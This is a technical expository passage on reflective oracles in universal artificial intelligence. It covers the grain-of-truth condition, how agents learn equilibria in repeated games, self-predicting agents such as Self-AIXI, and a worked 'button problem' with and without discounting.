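
They define a reflective AIXI in the same way. Its hypotheses include worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs, and if it learns that it lives in such a world, it plays roughly a Nash equilibrium.

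### The grain of truth

These results require the predictor to give positive weight to the process that produces the data. Kalai and Lehrer (1993) called this requirement a grain of truth in their work on learning in repeated games. Suppose another player follows a deterministic policy, a rule that fixes its action after every possible history, and the predictor gives that policy a weight of 1/1,000. The probability the predictor assigns to the player's actual sequence of actions never falls below 1/1,000. So it can give the player's next action a probability of 1/2 or less at most nine times, because ten such predictions would bring the probability of the sequence down to 1/1,024 or less.

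Agents who lack a grain of truth can repeat the failure in the button line. In the version where an agent that presses receives 0.9, suppose each agent sees what the earlier ones did. The agents start with two hypotheses: nobody ever presses (probability 0.05), or each agent presses with probability 1/2 (probability 0.95). Waiting is worth 0.95 to agent 0 and about 0.905 to agent 1, so both wait. Waiting is worth only about 0.826 to agent 2, so it presses. That press rules out the first hypothesis. Every later agent is then certain that somebody will press again, so they all wait. Further waits cannot correct their forecast, because neither hypothesis describes how the agents behave.

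Adding more hypotheses is hard because, if the agents choose the best response to their beliefs, the class of policies they consider has to contain those best responses, which may be more complicated than any policy already in the class. Wyeth and colleagues recount an example from Kalai and Lehrer of a class that does contain them, for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each policy in the class cooperates until some step t or until someone defects, then defects forever. Whatever a player believes about the other's t, some policy of this kind is a best response. But the example covers only one game. The class of all policies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each policy positive weight.

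Wyeth and colleagues use the class of all policies that machines with a given reflective oracle can carry out. Completion turns every machine into a policy, including machines that sometimes fail to halt, so listing the machines lists the class. They then look for a mixture of these policies that is itself in the class. A plain weighted average may not be in it, because a program can often only approach the weights from below, and the weights may add up to less than 1.

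Their solution is a machine Q that refers to itself. Let w_π be the weight of policy π, and let ζ (zeta) be the policy that results from completing Q. After a history h, Q returns action a with probability

Σ w_π π(h, a) / ζ(h),

where π(h, a) is the probability that π takes the actions in h and then a, and ζ(h) is the probability that ζ takes the actions in h. Q finds ζ(h) by querying the oracle about itself. If the probabilities for the different actions add up to less than 1, the oracle fills in the rest. Multiplying by ζ(h) shows that ζ gives each history at least as much probability as the weighted sum of all the policies does. So ζ belongs to the class, and it gives every policy in the class a grain of truth.

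The class also contains a best response to ζ. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount weights have a finite sum that a program can calculate to any precision. Rewards more than T steps ahead therefore add at most the discount weight remaining after T steps to an action's value. This lets a machine estimate the value of each action to any precision. The agent then uses one oracle query to compare the estimates, as in the one-shot case.

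Several theorems had suggested that no rich class with this property could exist. Nachbar's theorem requires, among other conditions, that for every randomising policy the class contain a deterministic policy that only takes actions that the randomising policy takes with more than some fixed probability. The oracle-based class does not meet this condition, because it contains a policy that, at step t, queries the oracle about what the t-th machine would do and does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is the t-th machine for some t, and at step t it takes an action that the contrary policy never takes.

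Foster and Young also argued that if the payoffs in Matching Pennies change by small random amounts, exact ties almost never occur, so rational players do not randomise and either fail to predict each other or pass up a chance to win. Wyeth and colleagues reply that arbitrary real-valued changes fall outside their countable class. They add that the oracle can complete non-halting machines in whatever way makes the two actions exactly equal in value. Successful learning in Matching Pennies thus depends on the same freedom that allows the false forecast in the button line.

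### What the players learn to do

Suppose the players know the rules of a repeated game, see all of each other's actions, and choose a best response to the belief that the others follow ζ. Wyeth and colleagues show that for every ε above 0, play eventually resembles an ε-equilibrium of the repeated game, with probability 1. In Matching Pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up choosing heads and tails about equally often. Nobody instructs them to randomise, and a player with fixed beliefs always has a deterministic best response.

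If players do not know the game, one who plays a best response to its beliefs may never discover a better option because it thinks exploring is too dangerous. Thompson sampling addresses this problem by having the player draw an environment at random according to its current beliefs, act for a while as if that environment were the real one, then draw again. Leike and colleagues proved in 2016 that if all players do this, each one's probability of acting within ε of a best response tends to 1. This holds even if the players do not know at the start that the others exist.

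Wyeth and colleagues point out that requiring all the players to share one reflective oracle is a weakness in the assumptions. They find it hard to see how this could be justified for people in general, but think it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind, and especially for an agent predicting itself.

The theorems also assume a fixed, finite number of players who act at every step and discount their rewards. None of them applies to the button line, where infinitely many agents act once each and do not discount.

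### Learning a rule that covers only some of the bits

A grain of truth for the whole environment is a strong requirement. A program that sorts incoming messages may be able to learn how each message determines its label, even if no computable process determines which messages arrive. Kusum studies such partial rules with a sequence in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits can be anything. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed in 2011 that Solomonoff induction in its usual form can fail to learn this rule. In their counterexample, the odd-numbered bits depend on the predictor's own forecasts, which no ordinary program can compute.

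The reflective predictor does learn the rule. Kusum compares it with a hypothesis that uses the predictor's forecasts for the odd bits and predicts each even bit correctly with certainty. The predictor is an oracle machine, so this hypothesis is one too, and it has positive weight. It can outperform the predictor only on the even bits. Its weight limits its total advantage over the predictor, so the predictor's forecasts for the even bits must approach certainty.

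The theorem also covers rules that give a probability, or only a range of probabilities, for some of the bits. It bounds the total error by the length of the rule's description plus a constant. If that sum is 100 bits, the expected number of forecasts that fall outside the permitted range by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500, however long the sequence is.

Kusum also proves a form of calibration. If the predictor keeps making forecasts between 0.6 and 0.7, and forecasts near the edges of that range count for less, the share of those bits that are 1 eventually gets arbitrarily close to the range. This holds for every sequence, including those that no oracle machine could generate.

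### Choosing an action from a forecast of later ones

AIXI plans by assuming that it will choose the best action at every later step. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead learns what it will do by observing itself. At each step, it does the following:

1. It updates its forecast of its own policy on the actions it has taken, and its forecast of the environment on the percepts it has received.
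2. For each available action, it calculates the expected discounted reward of taking that action now if its later actions follow the forecast.
3. It takes the action with the highest result.

The agent optimizes only its current choice, so it does not need to search through long plans. Wyeth and colleagues relate this to practical learning systems that speed up a slow search by training a model to imitate its results. They also think the agent plausibly describes people, who plan without knowing which policy they will end up following.

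*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) illustrates another advantage of self-prediction with a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation corrupts the robot's circuits and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, planning each time to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves there and avoid those rooms.

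Catt and colleagues assumed that the agent's policy belongs to the class it uses to predict itself, but did not construct such a class. Wyeth and colleagues construct one by using ζ as the self-forecast. Their proof that the agent's policy belongs to the class again depends on discounting, which lets a machine estimate the value of each action. They do not prove that the agent acts optimally.

The agent is optimal if its self-forecast is exactly right after every possible history and it discounts its rewards. Wyeth sketches a general argument. It is short when each step counts g times as much as the one before. Let D be the most that the agent's expected reward from any step onward falls short of the best achievable. The agent's choice is at least as good as taking the best policy's action now and then continuing as the agent would. That alternative loses nothing at the current step, and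 its later losses add up to at most gD after discounting. So D is at most gD, and since g is below 1, D is 0.

An agent's learned forecast of its own actions can be badly wrong about situations it has never entered. In an example that Wyeth credits to a researcher called Diffractor, an agent on an island wants to reach another one. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Reaching the other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5 and drowning is worth 0. If the agent thinks it would swim with probability 0.4, it values jumping in at 0.4, so it stays and never learns that it would have swum.

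Catt and colleagues rule out such cases with a technical condition, which Wyeth says essentially assumes the conclusion. He tried to replace the condition with a theorem that an agent is nearly optimal if it starts out nearly certain that it will keep choosing by the same rule. He later marked the proof as broken, because the agent can underestimate the reward it would get after actions it never takes, and he doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

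### Predicting actions and percepts together

Self-AIXI keeps separate forecasts for itself and its environment. Another design uses a single forecast for the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so the agent's actions can be evidence about the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a version of AIXI that does this with ordinary programs. Its own actions are too complex for any of its hypotheses, so it is not guaranteed to learn to predict them. Wyeth explains that its predictions can fail to converge if it takes sufficiently unfortunate actions, though nobody knows whether it would.

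A reflective oracle restores the guarantee. It also makes the choice between one joint forecast and two separate ones less important. Wyeth argues that the joint forecast and the product of the separate ones agree up to a constant factor, so either kind of agent can learn what the other assumes at the start.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops the joint design for groups of agents. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a description that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The prior favors short descriptions, and two similar agents take less space to describe together than two unrelated ones, so the agent expects from the start that its own behavior carries some information about the rest of the world. The paper uses reflective oracles to construct the reflective universal inductor, a predictor with a grain of truth in a class that includes all computable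 universes.

Agents with a grain of truth converge to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, up to a small error ε. Each agent's policy is then a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions relate to other agents' actions. This is a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium because an agent may be wrong about what would happen if it took actions it does not take.

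### A self-predicting agent at the button

None of these papers applies its agent to the button problem, so the results below are inferences from the papers' definitions. The example is the single decision-maker from the comparison with dynamic programming, who receives a reward of 1 for the first press and nothing for waiting.

With discounting, the agent presses the button immediately, whatever it predicts about its own behavior. Without discounting, the papers' formula for an action's value fails because it divides by the total discount weight, which is now infinite. The natural replacement omits the division and takes the limit of the expected total reward over the next m steps as m grows. The value of waiting is then the probability the agent assigns to ever pressing the button.

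An agent following this rule does not wait forever. If it always waited and had an exact forecast of itself, waiting would be worth 0 and pressing would be worth 1, so it would press. A learned forecast leads to the same choice. The policy "never press" belongs to the class, so ζ gives it some positive weight c. The forecast probability that the agent never presses is at least c, however long it has already waited. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 − c, which is less than 1 however small c is, so the agent presses at the first step.

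Without discounting, an agent that forecasts its own policy exactly can still act suboptimally if it has something to avoid. Suppose that the agent loses 1 the first time it presses a red button and nothing for later presses. If it will press the button at the next opportunity anyway, holding back now only postpones the loss. The two actions are tied, so the agent may press at once, although it would lose nothing by never pressing. In the proof of optimality, g is now 1, and "D is at most D" does not rule out a shortfall of 1. With discounting, a later loss counts for less, so the agent holds back at every step. An agent with the learned forecast ζ also holds back, because it gives some weight to never pressing.

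With the original button, the agent again waits forever if it does not calculate the limit. It can avoid this calculation by requiring only that the values agree from one step to the next. But a value of 1 at every step meets that requirement even if the agent always waits, as in dynamic programming.

The other way is to leave the calculation to the oracle. A program draws the agent's future actions from ζ, one after another, and returns 1 at the first press. Like the search machine S_i, this program never returns 0, so the oracle may answer as though a press were certain. If the oracle does this at every step, the agent always waits. After a long enough run of waits, ζ assigns a probability close to 1 to the agent never pressing, so the agent's self-forecast may be excellent. But the program still cannot return 0, because no finite run of waits establishes that the agent will never press.

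The difficulty does not arise for a press within a fixed number of steps m, because a program that looks m steps ahead always halts. Kusum also extends the learning theorem to events within the next m bits, but the bound on total error grows with m, and the theorem does not cover a press with no deadline.
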